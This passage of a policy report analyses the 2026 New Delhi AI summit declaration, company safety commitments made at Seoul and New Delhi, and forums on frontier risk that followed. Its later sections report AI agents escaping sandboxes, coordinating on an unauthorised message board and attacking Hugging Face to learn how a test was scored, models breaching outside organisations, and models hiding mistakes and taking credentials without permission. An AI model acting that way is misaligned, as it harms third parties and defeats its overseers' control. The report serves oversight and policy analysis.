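The original list also lacked several other large developing countries, including South Africa, Pakistan, Viet Nam, Argentina and Thailand. At the end of May, these five were still missing, as were Nigeria and Türkiye. Malaysia was also absent, although a Malaysian minister had been on the programme for a safety panel inside the summit venue.

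No pattern explains all of these cases. Pakistan's absence is unsurprising given its hostile relations with India. Nigeria's is harder to explain. It had signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and in New Delhi it supported the Trusted AI Commons, the shared library of testing tools, so it probably did not object to the safety section on principle. South Africa and Thailand had both signed the Paris statement, which was more demanding. Slow paperwork could plausibly explain some of the absences, though India kept the list open, and Colombia and others joined late.

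These gaps weaken India's claim to have brought the Global South together. Africa's most populous country and its most industrialised one did not sign, and neither did the African Union Commission, which had signed in Paris. Still, 90 countries is a large number for a statement on AI, and the first summit had only 28.

### Why the United States signed

Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI on the same day that Vaishnaw was counting signatures. He said the Trump administration had said this "many times". The United States still signed the declaration.

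The American signature is largely compatible with Kratsios's objection to central control of AI, because the New Delhi text provides for none. Countries that endorse it accept no rules, inspections or reporting requirements, and its preamble includes respect for national sovereignty. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, read the signature as part of a global move towards voluntary safety measures and faster innovation.

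The New Delhi text drops most of the wording that Washington had reportedly disliked in Paris, which supports this reading. It contains neither "inclusive" nor "diversity", and it mentions no UN bodies. The only environmental topic left is energy efficiency, which the endorsers justified partly by saying that cheaper systems might expand access and speed up local innovation. A few general phrases about international cooperation remain, but they are mild enough for a government that says it wants to help other countries adopt American technology.

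The United States also had a document it liked much better, a bilateral declaration with India released the same Friday. In it, the two governments agreed to pursue a global approach to AI that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined the Pax Silica chip alliance that day. Signing the host's main declaration had no downside for the United States and avoided losing some of this goodwill. This motive is inferred from the text and the timing, since American officials do not appear to have explained in any detail why they signed.

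Britain's signature is harder to explain. Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement because it found the text too weak on global governance and national security, and the New Delhi text is vaguer on both. Britain could point out that "security" was now in a heading, but by its own earlier standard it should have refused again. Its signature therefore strengthens the suspicion, which Downing Street had denied, that it refused in Paris more to stay close to Washington than because of those objections.

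The European Union and the United States supported the declaration with opposite aims. On the day Kratsios rejected global governance, the European Commission said in *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) that it would strengthen global AI governance by endorsing the declaration. The text was compatible with both aims, and the two governments backed it within about a day of each other.

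### Why China signed

China had few people in New Delhi to explain its endorsement of the declaration. The summit clashed with the Lunar New Year, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes one participant as saying that Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent". China does not seem to have published an official account of the endorsement.

China had signed the summit declarations at Bletchley and in Paris, but not the Seoul ministers' statement, which was the most specific of the texts on frontier risk and included thresholds and outside evaluations. The New Delhi text had no comparable provisions, and much of it suited Beijing. It called for respect for national sovereignty, referred approvingly to open-source AI applications at a time when Chinese companies were leading publishers of open models, and did not mention human rights. China usually prefers to discuss AI governance at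 the UN, and the declaration neither advanced nor harmed that preference.

China may have signed the declaration without caring much about it. It wants to be seen as a friend of developing countries and would have had trouble explaining a refusal to endorse wider access to AI, particularly after the United States had agreed.

### Was wide support worth the weak wording?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent AI safety campaigner, defended the result even though his own priorities had fared badly. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was that there were any at all. He said governments should build on them until they had binding laws that protected people from unacceptable risks.

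There is a reasonable argument for accepting weaker wording to gain wider support. Most frontier AI is built in the United States, and the Paris summit had shown how little a stronger text achieves without US support. A long list of supporters also helps later hosts, who can invite 90 governments to take part in something they have already joined. DFRLab, though critical of the summit, credited it with shifting the conversation from a few elite capitals to a more representative group, in which countries from Africa, Latin America and Asia were shaping the tone if not yet the substance.

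Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the American signature as evidence that the agenda had the AI industry's approval and did not meaningfully protect the public. Research ICT Africa, a policy research group in Cape Town, welcomed the challenge to the narrower agendas of earlier summits in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), but reported doubts among experts that the declaration could change the course of international AI governance.

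Kak is right that the American signature is informative, because a government that had rejected a mildly worded text a year earlier would not have accepted one that put any burden on its companies. But the EU, which has a binding AI law, also endorsed the declaration, and its companies' legal duties did not change. The breadth of support shows that the text constrains nobody, but not that the industry wrote it or that the endorsers share the industry's views.

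Russell's argument is also weak for a different reason. He was counting on governments to build on these commitments, but the declaration contains none on frontier risk. Bletchley's signatories had at least acknowledged particular dangers, so critics could later ask what they had done about cybersecurity or biological weapons. The Seoul ministers had set themselves a task with a rough deadline, so critics could see that they had missed it. Critics cannot hold governments to the New Delhi passage in the same way.

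The trade is easier to defend on access, where India's priorities lay and where the endorsers at least acknowledged actual platforms. But those platforms were voluntary and mostly had their own lists of supporters, so they could have gone ahead without the declaration. India achieved a diplomatic success by getting a long list of endorsers that included the United States, China and Russia, but in exchange it accepted a text that contained less about developing countries than the one agreed at Bletchley.

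The New Delhi signatories probably gave up less on safety than the word counts suggest, because the Paris signatories had already stopped discussing frontier AI, and had done so without American support. A government that wants to follow Russell's advice would do better to start from the Seoul ministers' statement, which both India and the United States signed in 2024 and which already describes the thresholds a binding rule would need.

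## What companies promised at Seoul and at New Delhi

The governments that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration left safety measures largely to industry, so the companies' promises matter more. Leading developers have made two sets of voluntary promises at the summits. In Seoul in May 2024, they promised to manage severe risks from frontier AI and to stop work on a model if they could not. In New Delhi in February 2026, they promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test their systems in more languages.

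### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments when Britain and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024. Ten were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Four more companies joined days before the Paris summit: Nvidia and Magic of the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI of China (MLex, 2025).

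Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, explaining in advance how it would look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it would do if it found them. Eight numbered clauses set out the companies' commitments.

In Clause I, the companies promised to assess a frontier model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would consider what the model can do, where people would use it, how well the safeguards work and, again as appropriate, the results of tests by outsiders such as independent evaluators or their home governments. These qualifications matter because a model can cause harm before release, since staff may already be using it inside the company or a thief may copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

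In clause II, the companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. A developer can base these on a model's capabilities (capability thresholds), an estimate of the risk, the strength of the safeguards, or the setting in which people use the model. It has to explain how it chose the thresholds, monitor how close its models are to them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The thresholds must also be clear enough for someone to assess whether a model has crossed one.

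Clause III covers the safeguards that keep a model within the thresholds, including changes to its behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights. When those safeguards are not enough, Clause IV lets a company continue only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below its thresholds. In the extreme, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government put this promise near the top of its press release and noted that companies from China and the UAE had made it too.

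Suppose a developer sets a threshold that no model may give someone with ordinary biology training substantial help in making a known pathogen. Before release, specialists test a new model and find that it crosses the threshold. The developer trains the model to refuse, adds a filter that checks questions and answers, and tightens security around the weights. The specialists then try to get past these safeguards. The developer can release the model if the safeguards hold, but if they fail and it can find no better ones, it has promised to stop developing the model and not to release it.

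In this example the developer alone chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The last four clauses are meant to limit that discretion. In clause V the companies promised to keep investing in better methods, and in clause VI they promised to give named people the responsibility and resources to carry out the promises.

The last two clauses cover disclosure. The companies would publish how they were carrying out their promises, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They would share more detail privately with trusted parties such as their home governments. They would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess the risks and check that a company is following its own framework, so a company could satisfy clause VIII by explaining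 that no outsiders take part.

Because the science was still developing, another provision allowed the companies to change their approaches to all eight clauses, as long as they announced the changes publicly and gave reasons. A company could use this provision to correct a badly chosen threshold, but also to lower one that had become inconvenient.

The signatories also made wider promises, including to let outsiders report security flaws and to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. They promised to use frontier AI to address the world's greatest challenges, so the Seoul commitments were not only about danger. But the commitments included nothing on languages or jobs, and they applied only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

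### The two New Delhi commitments

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026, at the summit's opening ceremony. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the business consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven signatories. Seven are foreign (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket). Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* omits Amazon and Cohere, possibly because the two lists were compiled at different times.

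All seven foreign companies that signed in New Delhi had also signed in Seoul. The other 13 Seoul signatories, including xAI, Mistral, Nvidia and the three Chinese companies, did not sign in New Delhi. None of the four Indian companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which would probably not cover their models yet. Despite its name, the New Delhi pact includes companies that do not build frontier AI.

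In the first of the two promises, the companies agreed to publish statistical findings from anonymised, aggregated and categorised usage data by the next AI summit, which Geneva will host in 2027. They can do this themselves or by contributing to international efforts. The aim is to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and education. Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’* gives the fullest account of the wording.

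To produce such figures, a company takes a sample of conversations, removes names and other identifying details, and sorts the conversations by subject or task, often using another AI model. It then publishes totals, leaving out groups so small that a reader could recognise someone in them. Anthropic has published such figures in its Economic Index since 2025, matching conversations to the tasks that make up different occupations.

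This would be useful to governments, because only the companies can now see what people ask their systems to do. But it would answer only part of India's question about jobs. The figures might show that a large share of Indian users want help with programming, but not whether software firms then hired fewer programmers. The companies said they wanted to allow comparison over time but did not promise to use the same categories, so a government may be unable to combine their figures.

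The second promise is to test AI systems in more languages and cultural contexts, and in more realistic local uses. The companies will work with local groups on tests for languages that developers have neglected. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), they can choose their own tools and methods. They can also choose which languages and which of their systems to test.

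### What would count as a breach

The table compares the main promises. The last two columns are an interpretation of the wording, because neither set of commitments defines a breach or appoints anyone to identify one.

| Promise | What the companies undertook | By when | How an outsider could check | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, framework | Publish a safety framework on severe risks, including thresholds | The Paris summit, February 2025 | Read the framework and compare it with the eight clauses | Publishing no framework, or one without thresholds |
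| Seoul, risk assessment | Assess each frontier model before release and, as appropriate, during training | Every frontier model | Read published test results, or test the model independently | Releasing a frontier model without assessing it |
| Seoul, halt | Not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | No end date | Difficult without access to the model and the company's internal tests | Continuing with a model that the company judges to be over a threshold |
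| Seoul, disclosure | Publish how the company is carrying out its promises, and give trusted parties more detail | No end date | Compare what the company published with what governments and evaluators know | Withholding information that is neither dangerous nor commercially sensitive |
| New Delhi, usage data | Publish anonymised statistics on the economic use of AI | The next summit, Geneva 2027 | Look for the statistics | Publishing none by the summit |
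| New Delhi, languages | Evaluate systems in some languages and contexts, with local partners | No date reported | Look for results, though the companies did not clearly promise to publish them | Doing no such testing at all |

The usage-data promise is better designed than the Seoul promise to halt in one respect, because it is easier to check whether a company has published usage statistics than whether it has crossed a danger threshold. Its deadline also makes it more definite than most of what governments agreed in New Delhi. But a company can keep it by publishing very little. Breaking it would only leave policymakers with less information, while breaking the halt promise could mean releasing a model that helps someone kill a large number of people.

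The series also has no permanent secretariat to follow up on either set of promises. In their July 2026 briefing, Velasco and colleagues called for a more durable secretariat and additional technical meetings, where governments could ask companies what they had done.

### How far companies have kept the Seoul promises

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest one to track. METR, an American research organisation that tests frontier models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, it showed that 11 of the 20 signatories had published a policy, and xAI's was still a draft. By December 2025, according to METR, Nvidia had also published one, bringing the total to 12.

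Of the other eight, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Ten of the 16 original signatories had kept this promise in some form. Nine of the 11 American signatories had done so, but none of the three Chinese ones.

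All the signatories promised to publish a framework. Some of the missing companies could fairly argue that they have no thresholds or tests to report because they do not build frontier models, but a company that had stopped building them could still have published a page saying so.

Counting documents also ignores their quality. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that monitors AI companies, concluded a week after the Paris summit that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept their promise. It counted Meta among them even though Meta had published a framework, so its test was stricter than METR's.

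*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 published frameworks. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 54 percent, three times the median of about 18 percent. The demanding standard partly explains the low scores, but not the gap between 18 and 54 percent, which companies could have closed by adopting each other's practices.

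The researchers also found the commitments so vague that outsiders could not easily predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response was adequate, or tell whether it had kept its word. This vagueness is directly relevant to clause II, in which the companies promised thresholds that someone could assess.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent broad assessment and covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework, and it found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had none. DeepSeek and Alibaba had none either, but they had never signed the Seoul commitments.

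The institute's findings suggest that companies have done best on risk assessment. It credited OpenAI with a broad set of evaluations and varied outside testing, and Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use of models. It was much more critical of how companies decide what to do with the results. xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. These weaknesses concern clauses IV and VI of the Seoul commitments, which would matter most in an emergency.

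The index has limits as evidence. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against extreme risks, and several panel members, including Stuart Russell, have significant concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

 

Four of the nine companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, so some of their low marks may reflect missing answers as well as bad practice. The institute's previous edition, announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), covered eight companies and reached a similar verdict.

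Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models, and can add the controls they need. It also argued that a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Many people in New Delhi would have agreed with this. But Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for open models. Developers cannot recall weights once they have published them, which is a reason to set thresholds before release.

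### Anthropic's revision of its pause promise

Before the Seoul summit, several companies had already promised to halt in some circumstances. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early frameworks set conditions for stopping development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised to pause if its safety measures didn't keep up with its models' abilities.

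Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, three days after India released the New Delhi Declaration. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company built the new policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, up to 3.4.

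The case for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little. Its rivals would carry on, and the more careful developer would lose influence over the technology, along with the revenue that pays for its safety research. A promise that a company would not keep under pressure is also misleading, and it may be better to admit this in advance.

The argument against it is that the exception would apply in a close race, when nobody has a significant lead and companies are most tempted to cut corners. If every leading developer in such a race adopted the same condition, none would have to stop, even if all had crossed their thresholds. An unconditional promise can also influence rivals and governments by showing them that at least one company is willing to accept the disadvantage of stopping. The strength of this second argument depends on whether the original promise had ever changed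 a competitor's behaviour, and there is little public evidence either way.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause, and that some companies had made them conditional on what competitors did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts. They still ranked Anthropic first overall, crediting it with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits, but they asked it to reverse the change.

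Whether the revision breaches the Seoul commitments depends on which of two provisions takes precedence. Clause IV has no exception for competition, so a company would break it by continuing with a model over its threshold because a rival was close behind. But the signatories also agreed that they could change their approach to any clause if they publicly explained why, and Anthropic could rely on that provision. If it covers the promise to halt, the promise only ever required companies to explain their reasons publicly before abandoning it.

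### Whether New Delhi replaced the Seoul commitments

The New Delhi summit did not formally cancel the promises companies made at Seoul. The companies had made those promises to Britain and South Korea, and India had no power to cancel them. Britain last updated the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025 to add signatories, and its update history lists no withdrawals. The published accounts of the New Delhi promises do not mention the Seoul ones, but the two are compatible, since a company can both test for dangerous abilities and publish usage data.

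At the summit itself, the new promises replaced the old ones. The consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) observed that safety was not a core theme and pointed to the New Delhi commitments as the summit's approach to governance. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people in the corridors had discussed risks ranging from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of these risks appeared in the official outcome. India could have asked the seven companies that signed both sets of promises to report on the first set before they made the second.

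There is a case for India's choice, because the Seoul commitments offered little to a government worried about jobs or about AI that works badly in its citizens' languages. The New Delhi commitments began to address these concerns. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI welcomed the emphasis on usage data and multilingual models, because its research had recommended documenting the effects of large models.

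Companies had also started neglecting their Seoul promises earlier. None presented its framework in Paris, and OpenAI loosened its policy ten months before the New Delhi summit. Companies have kept updating their frameworks, but the institute linked the recent updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. Legislators have thus done more than the last two summits to keep the frameworks in use and up to date.

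### How multilingual testing works

The language promise could serve both development and safety. Developers usually concentrate safety training on the few languages that dominate the rest of their data, so a model that reliably refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in a language it has seen less often. In a 2023 study of OpenAI models that the company has since replaced, Yue Deng and colleagues found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in languages with little training data as in widely used ones.

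A test of this starts with a set of requests that a safe model should refuse or handle carefully. Translators put them into each language and adapt them, because a literal translation may sound unnatural or refer to laws and customs that do not exist locally. Native speakers check the result. The testers then give every request to the model, grade the answers by hand or with a second AI model, and compare the share of acceptable answers in each language.

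Members of the international network of AI safety institutes tried this method in a joint exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain also took part. They tested two models with publicly available weights in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. More than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. India did not take part, although Telugu is one of its major languages.

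The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The reliability of the grading varied too, because the AI judge and the human reviewers agreed more in some languages than in others. Testers who use an AI judge to save money therefore face a problem. A judge that works poorly in a language may pass a harmful answer or fail a harmless one, and the error will look like a difference in the model being tested. The institutes recommended better adapted translations, more thorough checks on the AI judge's instructions, and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

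Sample size also matters. If the 6,000 prompts were spread evenly over ten languages and five types of harm, each combination would have about 120. If a model answered 80 percent of those acceptably, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 120), or about plus or minus 7 percentage points. Two languages would then need to differ by roughly 10 points on the same type of harm before testers could be confident that the gap was real, though comparing answers to the same prompt in pairs would reduce this. A company that tested 20 languages with a few dozen prompts each could easily report differences that were due only to chance.

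Tests of everyday performance work in much the same way but use different questions, such as whether a model gives correct farming advice in Marathi. The New Delhi signatories wrote mainly about this kind of test. They aspired to better performance and a high-quality experience for users, but did not promise to check whether safeguards work in every language. They could test both performance and safeguards with the same translators and local partners, at little extra cost. A government that wanted to connect India's agenda with the Seoul commitments could start by asking them to do this.

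### What the signatories have published since

By early October 2026, no signatory appeared to have published a report that it described as fulfilling the New Delhi commitments. None is late, since they have until the Geneva summit to keep the usage-data promise.

Some companies were already doing part of what they promised. Anthropic's Economic Index and the Microsoft research Simanjuntak cited on AI adoption in richer and poorer countries both predate the summit. A 2026 document from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes the index as tracking adoption across sectors and regions, but does not connect it with New Delhi. If Anthropic publishes another edition before Geneva, it will probably have kept its promise without doing anything new. The promise would matter more for companies that have published little about how people use their products.

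On languages, The Asia Group reported that Anthropic was developing locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organisations: Karya, which produces language data; Digital Green, which advises farmers; and Adalat AI, which develops courtroom tools. This is close to what the second promise describes, though the companies announced a plan at the summit, not results. Cohere's research arm also launched models there that cover more than 70 languages, but these are not evaluations.

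The Asia Group expected companies to report their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies started in 2023. Companies voluntarily submit accounts of their practices, and the OECD publishes them. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its next analytical review will draw on reports that arrived by 1 September 2026. Companies that missed that date can submit a report at any time, or publish their usage statistics themselves before the Geneva summit.

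## Where frontier risk was discussed after New Delhi

Governments kept discussing severe AI risks after the New Delhi summit, but mostly in other forums. Government testing bodies met in Seoul, the United Nations held its first general meeting on governing AI, and the United States and China agreed to talk to each other. The subject became more urgent in July 2026, when AI agents broke into an outside company's systems during a test.

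| Forum | Who takes part | What came of it in 2026 | Voice of developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes, under a new name | Nine countries and the EU | First shared guidance on testing | Kenya is a member |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 independent experts | A preliminary report | Members come from all regions |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | More than 170 countries, with companies, academics and civil society | Two days of discussion | Every government can attend |
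| UN Security Council briefing | 15 member states and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | A public warning | Several are elected members |
| White House accord | The US president and six companies | Voluntary promises on controls and audits | None |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | A plan for regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents | None |

### The network of safety institutes

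The network of AI safety institutes is the oldest of these forums. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, two months before the New Delhi summit, and dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the British government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The government linked testing to public trust, and trust to jobs and growth, but did not mention severe risk.

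The United States had renamed its own institute in 2025. On 29 May 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took "safety" out of the name of a consortium that had brought together more than 280 organisations. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports that the consortium will now promote American AI as well as measure it. It still has a group on chemical and biological security, so work on severe risks continues under the new name.

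The same is true of the network. Its members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, for outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the advice. A tester should first decide what an evaluation is for and choose benchmarks to match. The tester should then use settings and scoring that allow fair comparison between models, keep logs, and work hard to get the model's best performance, a practice known as capability elicitation.

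A model may fail a dangerous task only because of weak elicitation, such as poor instructions, too little time or no tools. The developer may then conclude that the model is below a capability threshold when a more skilled user could get it to do the task.

Three of the institutes also published papers on unsettled questions. The French institute advises testers to identify which decision a test will inform, then start with checks that need few resources and go further only if these find something. This approach would suit a country with few testers. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to publish as much as possible but hold back sensitive material, such as data on biological weapons or cyberattacks. That is sensible, but as a result governments outside the network will probably see less of the testing for catastrophic harm than of any other kind.

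India is still outside the network. It could follow the published guidance if it had a body to do so, but it has no part in writing the next edition, which will focus on agents.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to review the evidence on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue where governments discuss that evidence. It limited both to civilian uses.

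The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants, according to *The fever in Geneva*, a commentary by Inegbedion in Nigeria's Premium Times. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Balaraman Ravindran, who led the drafting of India's AI guidelines, is a member. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards.

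The panel has a stronger mandate than the group behind Bengio's other report because the UN's whole membership created it. However, it reviews existing research and cannot demand access to models, so its knowledge of the newest systems depends largely on what companies and testers choose to publish.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) put attendance at more than 170 countries, nearly twice the number that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Severe risk was openly discussed. UN News, in a preview carried as Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), asked whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm. The wording recalls Bletchley, but every developing country could attend this meeting. An inclusive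 meeting can evidently discuss severe risk, although that many governments cannot discuss it in much depth in two days.

Rebecca Finlay, head of Partnership on AI, co-led the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, written before the session, Finlay (2026) hoped for a roadmap to connect scientific efforts that had developed separately, including a forthcoming report on AI safety by researchers from the Global South. She also wanted to link the testing network to the UN panel so that more countries would have a say in what the institutes measure. This would fix one of the network's weaknesses without requiring every government to build an institute first.

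Governments took part in Geneva but had no power to make binding rules there. As delegates arrived, Inegbedion quoted António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, as saying that governments must "turn global participation into global action".

### The agent incidents and the calls to slow down

Four days after the Dialogue ended, OpenAI's AI agents began attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

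Another case emerged at the end of July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected behaviour, including models that hid mistakes and obtained credentials without permission (Shinde, *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*, 2026).

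These were partly ordinary security failures, and the developers could have prevented much of the damage by isolating their tests properly. But the agents also took actions that nobody had asked for, and in the Hugging Face case they did so together. When the Bletchley signatories warned of unintended loss of control, there were few examples outside the laboratory. Governments now had several small-scale examples with named victims.

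On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*. He called for independent evaluators to check the most powerful systems and for frontier companies in democracies to agree on common standards. Anthropic committed to independent evaluation, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

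JD Vance's complaint in Paris that safety rules benefit incumbents also applies to this proposal, since a coordinated slowdown among today's leaders might help them keep their lead. It applies less to the scientists who wrote an open letter a month later. Around 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. They wanted developers to keep new frontier models off outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, adds that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. That may be true inside the EU, but most countries have no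 such law.

### The White House accord and the Security Council

The American government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Report noted.

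All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and four had also signed the New Delhi ones. The promise of an auditor goes further than the Seoul commitments, which let a company comply by explaining that no outsiders checked its work. But the companies made their Seoul promises to Britain and South Korea as hosts, and they made the new ones only to their own government. The accord gives officials in Nairobi or New Delhi no standing to ask what an auditor found.

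Six days before the signing, Altman and Amodei had briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press covered the meeting in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). Unlike the other bodies in the table, the Council can impose sanctions and authorise force, but the United States and China are among the five permanent members that can veto its decisions. Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan and Somalia held elected seats that year, so some developing countries heard the warning directly, but India did not have a seat.

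### The US–China dialogue

When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Most leading AI developers are based in these two countries, so an agreement between them could change more than a declaration with 90 signatures.

The two governments published slightly different accounts. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because he dislikes the usual term, according to ChinaTechNews in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House name therefore does not limit the talks to machines that outperform people. The White House account set the next exchange for no later than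 November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Neither announcement defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word covered a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The channel would mainly be useful in a case like the one at Hugging Face. If agents from an American laboratory entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide quickly whether it was deliberate. A call to Washington could settle the matter if American officials knew what had happened.

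A government contacted through the channel might not know that a company in its country was involved in an attack. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI did not work out until the 20th, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. During that week, an American official would have had nothing to tell a foreign caller, or might have sincerely denied any American involvement. The channel therefore needs rules requiring companies to detect such events and report them quickly to their own governments. The scientists' proposed registry would help, but an agreement between two leaders does not create one.

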